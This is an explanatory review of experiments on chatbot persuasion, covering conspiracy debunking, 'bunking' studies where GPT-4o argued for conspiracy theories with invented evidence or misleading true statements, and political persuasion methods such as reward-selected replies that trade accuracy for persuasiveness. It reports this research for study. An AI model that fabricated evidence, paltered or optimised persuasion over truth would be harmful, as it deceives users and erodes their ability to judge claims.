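For a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) had 25 adults each hold a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. In 15 of the conversations, the model respectfully challenged the claim of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. In the other 10, it invited participants to reconsider their favorite genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups. Conway concluded that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs that rest on mistrust, moral conviction or party loyalty.

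Twenty-five people are too few to support that. If individual changes vary as much as they did in the health study, groups of 15 and 10 would have to differ by about 14 points on a 100-point scale for the difference to stand out from chance. Few of the much larger debunking experiments produced an effect that big. The median change can also be zero when the average is not. If 6 of the 15 had dropped by 25 points and the other 9 had not moved, the average drop would be 10 points. Conway also found that the model strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants didn't all get the same treatment. The larger election studies by Hopkins and colleagues, which found drops of about 3 points, are much better evidence that this belief is hard to change.

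### What else the model was doing

Costello and colleagues published the transcripts of their 2024 dialogues, and three outside researchers, Claire Wardle, Pete Brown and David Scales, studied how people responded to the chatbot and resisted it. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), they report that the chatbot wrote 1,401,466 words based on one paragraph of instructions. In that paragraph, Costello and colleagues asked it to persuade people using their own reasoning and to help them reflect on their beliefs. They didn't mention counseling techniques, but the model often behaved as if it were doing motivational interviewing, a method in which a counselor draws out a client's own reasons for changing. It asked open questions, affirmed what people said, reflected it back to them and summed it up.

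The 2024 participants therefore received something like counseling along with the evidence. Wardle and colleagues argue that some effects researchers attribute to the arguments may also come from how people picture the machine, for example as an expert with access to all knowledge. They think it is still largely unknown why these models persuade so well.

Later experiments partly separate the effect of courtesy from that of evidence. In the version of the dialogue without evidence, the model could still affirm, reflect and summarize, but belief didn't fall. Ballot and colleagues tested nearly the reverse. To make the replies pass as human, they had a second copy of the model rewrite each one under rules printed in the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*. The rules banned complimenting people, restating or summarizing their views, acknowledging the other side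 and asking rhetorical questions. This excluded most of what Brown and his colleagues had noticed in the transcripts and made the messages less polite. Belief still fell by 7.9 points more under the AI label than in the control group. The study had no polite version for comparison, so it can't show whether courtesy adds anything, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

The effect of tailoring is harder to judge. Costello and colleagues conclude in *Just the Facts* that the counterarguments work because they address a person's specific reasons for the belief. Removing the evidence doesn't test that, since it removes tailored and general evidence alike. Meyer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a chatbot arguing that genetically modified organisms are safe did no better than a plain list of the same arguments. But people's worries about modified crops may be more alike than their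 reasons for believing in a conspiracy, in which case a list would cover most of those worries.

We learn less from the experiments about the people who resisted. "I can't argue with a computer," one participant wrote, and another was tired of talking to "a pile of wires." Some dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources, and others thought liberals had programmed it. Resistance was central among those most invested in their theory. Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with a chatbot may have strengthened some of these people's beliefs, which would be hidden by an average drop in belief.

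They also object that a randomized trial can't control the treatment when every conversation is different. Random assignment can still establish the average effect of a given model with given instructions, but another model, or the same one with other instructions, might have a different effect.

The debunking experiments also don't test how people treat bad evidence. The most important comparison in *Just the Facts* was between evidence and no evidence. The 2024 fact-check found almost nothing false, so participants there had few falsehoods to catch. To learn whether people would catch them, researchers need a model that argues for the conspiracy theory, as in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an early version of the bunking paper. The debunking results show that people change their minds in response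 to what looks to them like relevant evidence, but people who couldn't tell sound evidence from invented evidence would do the same.

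## The same method used to promote conspiracy theories

In the bunking paper, Costello and colleagues kept the debunking procedure but assigned the model to argue either for a conspiracy theory or against it. Across four studies with 3,996 Americans, they measured how much each person's belief changed.

### People who could go either way

To compare bunking with debunking, the researchers asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with reasons for believing it and for doubting it. A language model screened the answers and rejected any that expressed firm belief or firm disbelief, though participants could try once more. The researchers then kept only people who rated their theory above 25 and below 75. They didn't use committed believers because someone who rates a theory at 90 can rise only 10 points. Bunking skeptics and debunking believers would not have been a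 fair comparison either, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could send it up to ten messages and stop after two. The instructions allowed the model to lie except in Study 3.

This allows a fair comparison between the two directions, but only among people who already thought a theory might be true. These studies don't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone who finds the theory ridiculous.

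### Belief rose about as far as it fell

In Study 1, the researchers had 1,092 participants talk with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. An automated evaluator judged that the model argued for its assigned side in 97 percent of the conversations meant to promote a conspiracy theory and 98 percent of those meant to debunk one. Average belief started at about 55, then rose by 13.6 points among people whose AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those whose AI argued against it.

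The difference between those two shifts was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 4 points in favor of bunking to about 1 point in favor of debunking. Study 1 is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for debunking, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

One participant in Study 2 wrote that the government spreads chemtrails, the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control people's behavior, and rated this claim at 49. The model agreed and offered made-up evidence. Over the conversation, the participant went from mild worry to saying that people needed to stand up to those in power, and the rating rose to 99. The researchers chose this extreme case as an illustration, but the model was ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place.

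The average shifts were similar, but the sizes of individual shifts differed. In Study 1, 16 percent of the debunking group shifted by 40 points or more in the model's direction, compared with 7 percent of the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that it convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to drop theirs more completely. They raise the possibility that truth has an advantage in producing large or lasting changes of mind.

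Part of that difference may come from the rating scale, because people who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points and people who start below 40 can't fall by 40. With an average starting rating of 55 and a standard deviation of about 11, roughly a third of participants would have started too high for such a rise, while fewer than one in ten would have started too low for such a fall. Among people who had room to move that far, the shares become something like 18 percent for debunking and 10 percent for bunking, so the gap is smaller but remains.

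The missing control group matters most for the claim that the two effects are equal, because any drift that would have happened anyway inflates one measured effect and shrinks the other. If these participants would have drifted down by 1.4 points, as the control group did in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, then bunking added 15.0 points and debunking removed only 10.7. Upward drift would tilt the comparison the other way. Nobody knows which way uncertain people drift, since the earlier control groups consisted of believers. Drift doesn't affect the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in Study 1.

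As in the 2024 study, the conversations also affected how inclined people were to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. Bunking made them slightly more inclined and debunking made them slightly less so.

In Study 2 the researchers repeated the experiment on 814 people using ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, and the safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, the same rate as the version without safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points under bunking and fell by 12.9 points under debunking, and the difference in size between the two effects was again well within what chance could produce.

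The bunking model had less sound material to work with, but being free to invent evidence seems to have made up for that.

### How people rated the AI that misled them

Participants in Study 1 rated the AI after the conversation, before they learned that it might have deceived them. The bunking AI averaged 4.11 on a five-point scale for argument strength, and the debunking AI averaged 3.84. Participants also said that the bunking AI gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and was more collaborative. They found the two about equally unbiased. Study 2 had the same pattern. One sentence in the paper, which pools the studies, favors the debunking AI. It conflicts with the abstract and with the figures for each of these two studies, which are safer to rely on.

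The AI that argued for conspiracy theories scored better for collaboration because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, and it agreed with their suspicions while the other AI told them they were mistaken. It may have scored better for novelty because someone who has heard the official account many times will find a made-up document more surprising than another summary of it.

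The scores for argument strength are more troubling because they bear directly on Scott Alexander's reason for not changing his mind. On average, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories, nearly all of which were false, slightly higher than the arguments against them. Each participant heard only one side, so the ratings don't rule out some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. But thinking highly of an argument after one sitting with one source was a poor sign that its conclusion was true.

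Talking to either AI raised people's trust in the technology, even though the bunking conversations were full of invented evidence. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the statement that one generally trusts AI such as ChatGPT rose by 0.52 points after bunking and 0.37 points after debunking. The difference between the two increases is tiny, and in Study 2 it was borderline statistically significant.

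### Who moved most

In the first three bunking studies, people who said they distrusted AI don't seem to have been reliably harder to mislead. In the 2024 debunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But in an early version of the bunking paper, which covers those first three studies, Costello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between people's initial trust in AI and how much they changed their minds. They measured trust with a single question, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

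General belief in conspiracies did matter. In all three studies, the more conspiracy theories people accepted in general at the start, the less debunking moved them compared with bunking. This is what one would expect from people who judge a new claim by how well it fits what they already think. Someone who believes that governments routinely stage events will easily accept one more staged event and find an official denial unconvincing. A chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories would therefore have the advantage with the people who most need debunking.

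Political ideology made a difference in Study 1, but the researchers couldn't reproduce this in the next two studies. All of these analyses were exploratory, so the pattern that appeared in all three studies deserves much more weight than the ideology effect.

### Telling the model to be accurate

Study 3, with 818 people, again used ordinary GPT-4o but added a truth constraint. The researchers told the model to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence," even if the conspiracy it was arguing for had never happened. Everything else stayed the same.

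To see whether the model obeyed, they extracted its factual claims and had a web-connected AI from Perplexity rate each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims scoring below 40 as false. They focused on checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory, and the average conversation had 12 or 13 of these.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
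| Model | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Ordinary GPT-4o | Ordinary GPT-4o with truth constraint |
| Rise in belief from bunking | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief from debunking | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Bunking lost more than 60 percent of its effect under the truth constraint, while debunking was about as effective as before. In Study 2, a person talking to the bunking model heard roughly three false claims that mattered to their theory, while most people in Study 3 would have heard one or none.

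Some of this drop happened because the model did not always follow its instructions. According to the early version of the paper, it argued for the conspiracy theory in only about 85 percent of the bunking conversations. The researchers read the other 60 or so and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, at least as much as with deliberate debunking.

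We can use these figures to separate the two causes. In the early version, the average rise in belief under the truth constraint was 4.8 points, slightly different from the final figure. If 15 percent of the conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, the remaining 85 percent must have raised it by about 8. The same model without the constraint raised it by 11.9. So roughly half of the lost effect came from conversations in which the model wouldn't promote the theory, and the other half from weaker persuasion when it did. (The early version describes the loss among the willing conversations as 67 percent, but its own averages suggest that 67 percent is about the share that remained.)

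Comparing debunking with only the conversations in which the model agreed to promote a theory could be unfair, since the model may have refused to promote the theories that were hardest to defend. Costello and colleagues therefore generated the reply the model would have given if assigned the other side, and kept only the theories it would have argued both ways. Debunking was still ahead by 3.2 points. The margin of error runs from 0.2 to 6.1 points, so the truth has a real but modest advantage, which may be very small.

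The researchers draw a further conclusion about the model itself. If GPT-4o could avoid most of its false claims as soon as someone told it to, then it had the information to tell them apart, and the falsehoods in Study 2 were not simply mistakes. They write the risk of deception as a product:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI tries to deceive) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

The truth constraint reduced both factors. The model tried less often, and its attempts moved people less when it did.

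The constraint doesn't protect people from someone who wants to mislead them, because whoever writes the model's instructions has to include it, and a propagandist would leave it out. The person chatting with the model normally can't see those instructions. Study 3, which Costello and colleagues present as a proof of concept, does show that chatbot companies could tilt their models toward the truth without making them much less useful for debunking.

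### Misleading people with true statements

When told to argue for conspiracy theories using only true statements, the model still raised belief in them by an average of 4.6 points, and by perhaps 8 when it complied. Costello and colleagues explain this as paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A model can choose suggestive facts, leave out context that would make them harmless, or put two facts side by side so that the listener draws a connection that isn't there.

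Chemtrails are an example. Governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and the American military did it secretly during the Vietnam War. Aircraft do leave long white trails. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct in these statements, but someone who heard only them might reasonably think chemtrails were fairly likely. That person would not have heard that the trails are mostly ice, formed when water vapor in the exhaust freezes, or that seeding clouds for rain has nothing to do with controlling behavior.

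The main evidence for paltering comes from sorting the conversations by how accurate the model's claims were. Bunking evidently doesn't need many lies. In the early version, belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of each study's bunking conversations, by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The first two increases are close to the overall effect, and the third matches the estimate for conversations in which the model argued its side.

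This evidence has two weaknesses. Accuracy was not experimentally assigned and varied by topic, so the most accurate quarter of conversations may include more of the theories that have true facts in their favor. People who picked such theories might have been easier to persuade anyway. Also, the most accurate quarter in Study 1 was accurate only relative to the other conversations, because that model often made false claims.

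Measured accuracy also depends on which claims are counted. In the early version, the researchers counted all factual claims and found the bunking and debunking models equally truthful under the truth constraint, with average scores of 90 and 91. When they counted only claims that bore on the theory, the scores were 85.6 and 89.9. The bunking model was therefore slightly less accurate on the relevant claims, and some of the remaining 4.6 points may come from ordinary falsehoods rather than paltering.

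The fact-checker was itself a language model, and nobody on the team checked all 95,707 claims by hand. In earlier work it agreed well with human fact-checkers, which makes the large differences in the table believable. But a model that searches the web may give a low score to a true claim about an obscure event because it can't find a source. That would lower the scores for bunking more than for debunking, since conspiracy theories rely on obscure events. The researchers also hadn't planned these accuracy analyses in advance, unlike their main comparison.

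Paltering is harder for someone judging an AI's argument to catch than false claims are, because looking up each claim will only show that it is true. The reader would have to find out what the model left out, which usually means reading someone who disagrees with its argument.

### Newer models

The first three studies used GPT-4o, so the results might have been a quirk of one model. Study 4 tested four frontier models, with their normal safeguards and with instructions that allowed them to lie. Across the models, Costello and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the truth had an advantage.

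The exception was GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, which almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories and mostly argued against them when told to argue for them. This was a much bigger change than the truth constraint had produced, and it came from how OpenAI had built the model, since the researchers' instructions still allowed it to lie. In Study 3, the conversations in which GPT-4o argued against its assigned side lowered belief about as much as real debunking did. A model that does this nearly every time might work as a debunker no matter who instructs it.

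GPT-5.2 shows that models can have such a safeguard, but not that most do. GPT-4o came from the same company, and its safeguards didn't stop it in 97 percent of the conversations in Study 2. A person using a chatbot in another company's app may not know which model it runs on. Refusal also works only as well as the model's judgment about which theories are false. Nearly all of the participants' theories were false, so a blanket refusal would rarely have been a mistake in this sample, but it would be a mistake when someone suspects a conspiracy that later turns out to be real.

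Comparisons between the individual models are probably rough. The first three studies account for 2,724 of the participants, which leaves about 1,270 for the fourth. If they were spread evenly over four models and two directions, each combination had about 160 people. Judging from how much individuals varied in Study 1, the effects of bunking and debunking with a single model would have to differ by 4 or 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Samples of this size are large enough to detect a model that refuses, but they could easily miss a truth advantage as small as the one in Study 3.

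### Believing a theory and posting about it

A conspiracy theory does much of its damage when people spread it, and belief ratings are private, so the researchers also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on what people wrote and bunking had little effect, a clear advantage for truth that was missing from the belief ratings.

One plausible reason is that bunking didn't make most people sure. Someone who started at a belief of 55 and gained 13.6 points would end at about 69, which is still closer to uncertain than to definitely true. People may think a theory is somewhat likely but not want their friends to see them say so. Posting something false can be embarrassing, while posting a cautious or skeptical view rarely is, so a small loss of confidence may be enough to change what people post even when a small gain isn't.

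This gives some hope that a bunking chatbot's influence would not spread far, though participants were writing for researchers and not for their own followers. But someone who was bunked may still act on the belief, for example by skipping a vaccine they now think is likely part of a plot, without ever posting about it.

### Undoing the damage

Costello and colleagues couldn't ethically leave participants believing claims a model had made up, so everyone in the bunking groups went through a correction. They read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, answered questions to confirm that they understood this, and then talked to a second AI. This AI had the whole earlier conversation, including the first model's instructions, and was instructed to find the false claims and correct each one in detail. Participants then rated their theory for a third time.

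In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after bunking, to 5.8 points below its original level. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the original level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10. The researchers conclude that people can be talked out of beliefs that an AI has talked them into.

Learning that a source lied should return your belief to where it was before you listened. These participants ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had before the first conversation, so the correction must have done more than remove the first model's influence. It probably supplied evidence against the theory itself, although participants who had just learned that an AI had misled them may also have overreacted or given the answer the researchers obviously wanted.

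Correction looks less complete when compared with debunking from the start. In Study 1, people who had heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, about 6 points lower than those who had been bunked and then corrected. In Study 2 the difference was almost 10 points. This doesn't prove that the false claims had a lasting effect, because the corrector's task was to rebut particular claims, not to make the whole case against the theory. But the results don't support the idea that being misled and then corrected leaves a person as well off as hearing the truth first.

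The conditions were also about as favorable to correction as they could be. The correction came within minutes, the researchers themselves said that the AI might have misled people, and the corrector knew exactly what the first model had claimed. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled usually don't know it, and nobody has the transcript. If paltering misled them, there may also be no false claims to correct.

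Nobody knows how long the effect of bunking lasts, because the researchers measured it only in the minutes after the conversation and then deliberately corrected it. Debunking effects have ranged from no measurable loss after two months to a loss of about half after five weeks. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes political experiments in which about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If bunking faded at similar rates, an initial rise of 13 points would shrink to between 4 and 7 points after a month without any correction. The effect could also last longer if people became curious about a theory and looked for more of the same, or fade faster if they looked it up and found that the evidence didn't exist.

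## Moving political attitudes

When a debunking dialogue makes someone doubt that the moon landings were faked, researchers can call the change a correction because they know the theory is false. They can't do that when a chatbot persuades someone to support a higher minimum wage. Experts can't settle that question, because economists dispute some of the evidence, and two people who agree on all of it may still disagree about whether better pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others.

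Researchers who study political persuasion measure how far attitudes move, how long the change lasts and whether the model's claims are true, but they don't score the change itself as right or wrong. They also have models argue for both sides. If one model moves people toward a policy and another moves similar people away from it, the two groups can't both have moved toward the right answer, and the ratings don't show which one did.

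People can change their political views for good or bad reasons. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes an ideal in which voters weigh the evidence for a range of views and accept the better argument. This works only if they can get reliable information about many positions. Participants in most of these experiments heard one position, from a model instructed to persuade them, so a lot depends on whether its claims were true.

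### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models. The procedure was much like that of the debunking experiments, except that participants rated their agreement with a randomly assigned political position. The 707 positions were balanced between liberal and conservative. Participants could leave after two rounds and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven rounds and nine minutes. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

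In two of the three experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. The message moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o had written it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, had. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 points further. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect was left. (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* puts this at about half, which is higher than the paper's own figure.)

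Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what makes some conversations more persuasive than others, starting with model size, which they measured by the computation used in a model's initial training. Their largest model had used tens of thousands of times as much as their smallest. Each tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of about 1.6 points. The gain was similar, 1.8 points, among open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had prepared themselves.

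Post-training, the work a company does on a model after its basic training, seems to matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which are thought to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimate that a model would need more than a hundred times the computation of the largest current ones to gain that much from size alone, though this assumes that the trend continues far beyond the models they tested.

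The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. First they trained a small and a large version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no measurable effect. Then they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the Llama models achieved without it.

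This method raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards companies put on their own models. Such people would first need tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings, which are expensive to collect. On the companies' own models, the method added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because those models' drafts were so alike that choosing among them made little difference.

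Changing only the instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and this moved people 8.34 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, moving them 10.60 points, or 27 percent more than the simplest prompt. Prompts to appeal to a person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing (a technique called deep canvassing), did worse than the simplest prompt. Those techniques may still work when people use them, since a machine's sympathy may be less convincing than a person's.

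Personalization made the least difference. Some models received the participant's first rating and written explanation, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This added an average of 0.43 points, a small gain given how many people have worried about political messages aimed at individuals since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used them in the 2016 Brexit and Trump campaigns. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two smaller American studies that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic message. The two teams' results on tailoring are compatible, because a study needs tens of thousands of participants to detect a gain of half a point. They do disagree about interaction, and the far larger British samples are the better evidence.

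In testing personalization, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the benefit of knowing something about a person beforehand. Chatbots without personal information could still read what people wrote during the chat and answer it, so the result also doesn't show that a chatbot gains nothing by responding to a person's reasons.

### The number of claims

The facts-and-evidence prompt led the researchers to count the checkable claims a model made in a conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o did the counting, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasiveness across all versions of the experiment,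 and for 75 percent among the companies' own models.

It is less clear that the extra claims themselves persuade people. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence may also make the model sound more serious or stay on the subject. The reward method for the Llama models added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The method must have improved something else as well, such as the choice of claims or the way the model presented them.

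### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent met that threshold. The professional fact-checkers mostly agreed with the model's ratings, although they checked only messages written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies for their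 predicted effect also lowered the Llama models' accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points.

To estimate the effect of using every method at once, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then looked at how far the attitudes of the people in them had moved.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
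| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

A person in an average conversation heard about one inaccurate claim and nearly five accurate ones. In the most persuasive conversations, people heard nearly seven inaccurate claims and about sixteen accurate ones, and a nine-minute chat left them little time to tell which were which.

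Nothing in the study suggests that falsehoods persuade better than true claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author of the study who also worked on the debunking experiments, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that Rand suspects a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

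Hackenburg and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that inaccurate claims don't in themselves make AI more persuasive. Versions of the experiment with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling the large Llama model to use made-up information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this second test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The bunking experiments are a better test of the effect of lying. In those, the model was more persuasive when it was free to lie, although it was usually defending something false and had few true claims available.

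Accuracy didn't always fall as persuasion rose. Among the open models that the researchers had prepared in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. A company that wanted a model to be both persuasive and accurate could probably come closer than most of these models did, but a campaign that cares only about persuasion has no reason to try. Even a model with a perfect accuracy score could mislead people with true statements.

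### Voters and candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand and Gordon Pennycook, published a study in *Nature* in December 2025 that applied the same approach to elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they had 2,306 people rate their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Each person then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversation lasted three rounds and that the researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

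According to Waldron, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, though some press reports give 2.3 for the smaller figure. The larger shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Models that talked about policy shifted voters more than models that talked about the candidate's personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

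Chatbots had much larger effects elsewhere. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), they moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report a shift of more than 10 points in an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. One likely reason for the gap is that most Americans already knew Trump well by his third campaign. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about.

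A shift of a few points in how someone rates a candidate seldom changes a vote. News Central TV cites Rand as saying that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention after the chat. One in 25 could still decide a close election if a campaign reached everyone, but these people had agreed to take part in a study, and Rand points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it.

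The models were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening the support of people who already agreed, partly because the scale leaves strong supporters little room to move up. As a result, both models mostly drew people toward the middle. The ratings don't show that a well-informed voter would end up there.

As in the British study, much of the persuasion came from facts. Lin and colleagues classified 27 persuasive strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. When they kept a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

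Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people gave the same result, so bias in the fact-checker probably doesn't explain the difference. Pennycook compares the pattern to a common finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones. Models learn from text people have written, and Vargiu and Nai think the models' knowledge may be uneven, so that they have less accurate material to draw on for one side. They also point out that the models made these errors despite instructions to remain factual.

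This difference can help a voter judge how far to trust a chatbot's claims for each side, but it doesn't show whom she should vote for. A model can defend a good policy with bad statistics, and someone may reasonably prefer a candidate for reasons that don't depend on any of the chatbot's claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

These effects would be less worrying if a capable person could achieve the same. Hackenburg and a partly different team tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026 under a slightly different title and since revised. The studies cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three studies, the partner tried to move them toward one of ten positions on British policy, usually over about 14 minutes.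 A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers recruited strong opponents for the AI and gave them incentives to try hard. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions by vote and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The best performers could win up to £1,000, and both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. In a later study, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of conversations, competed against the AI for £140 an hour.

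| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they used 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed did better than the average AI.

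The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did only as well as the coached debaters.

This fits the idea that the number of claims matters, though the limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages together. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, but the gains shrank as the number grew. The unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the slow one and moved people only about 4 points further.

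The participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked to persuasion and to the feeling of having learned a lot about as strongly as accurate ones were. Accuracy varied widely between models, and someone talking to an inaccurate one would have had little warning.

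The study's conditions favored the AI. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, which the researchers admit may have slowed them down. The canvassers, who normally work by voice and in person, had to type to strangers. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than any of these experts. The result is strong evidence about typed conversations between strangers, which make up a good deal of modern campaigning, and weaker evidence about anything else.

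To test whether the AI's lead extended to what people do, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a canvasser, a neutral chatbot or Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude clearly raised more. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, however. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political acts, such as signing petitions, in a separate experiment.

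In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three studies rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The money experiment's effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. Changes in policy attitudes may fade faster than doubts about a conspiracy theory because people keep hearing the other side in the news and from friends, whereas few people hear new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

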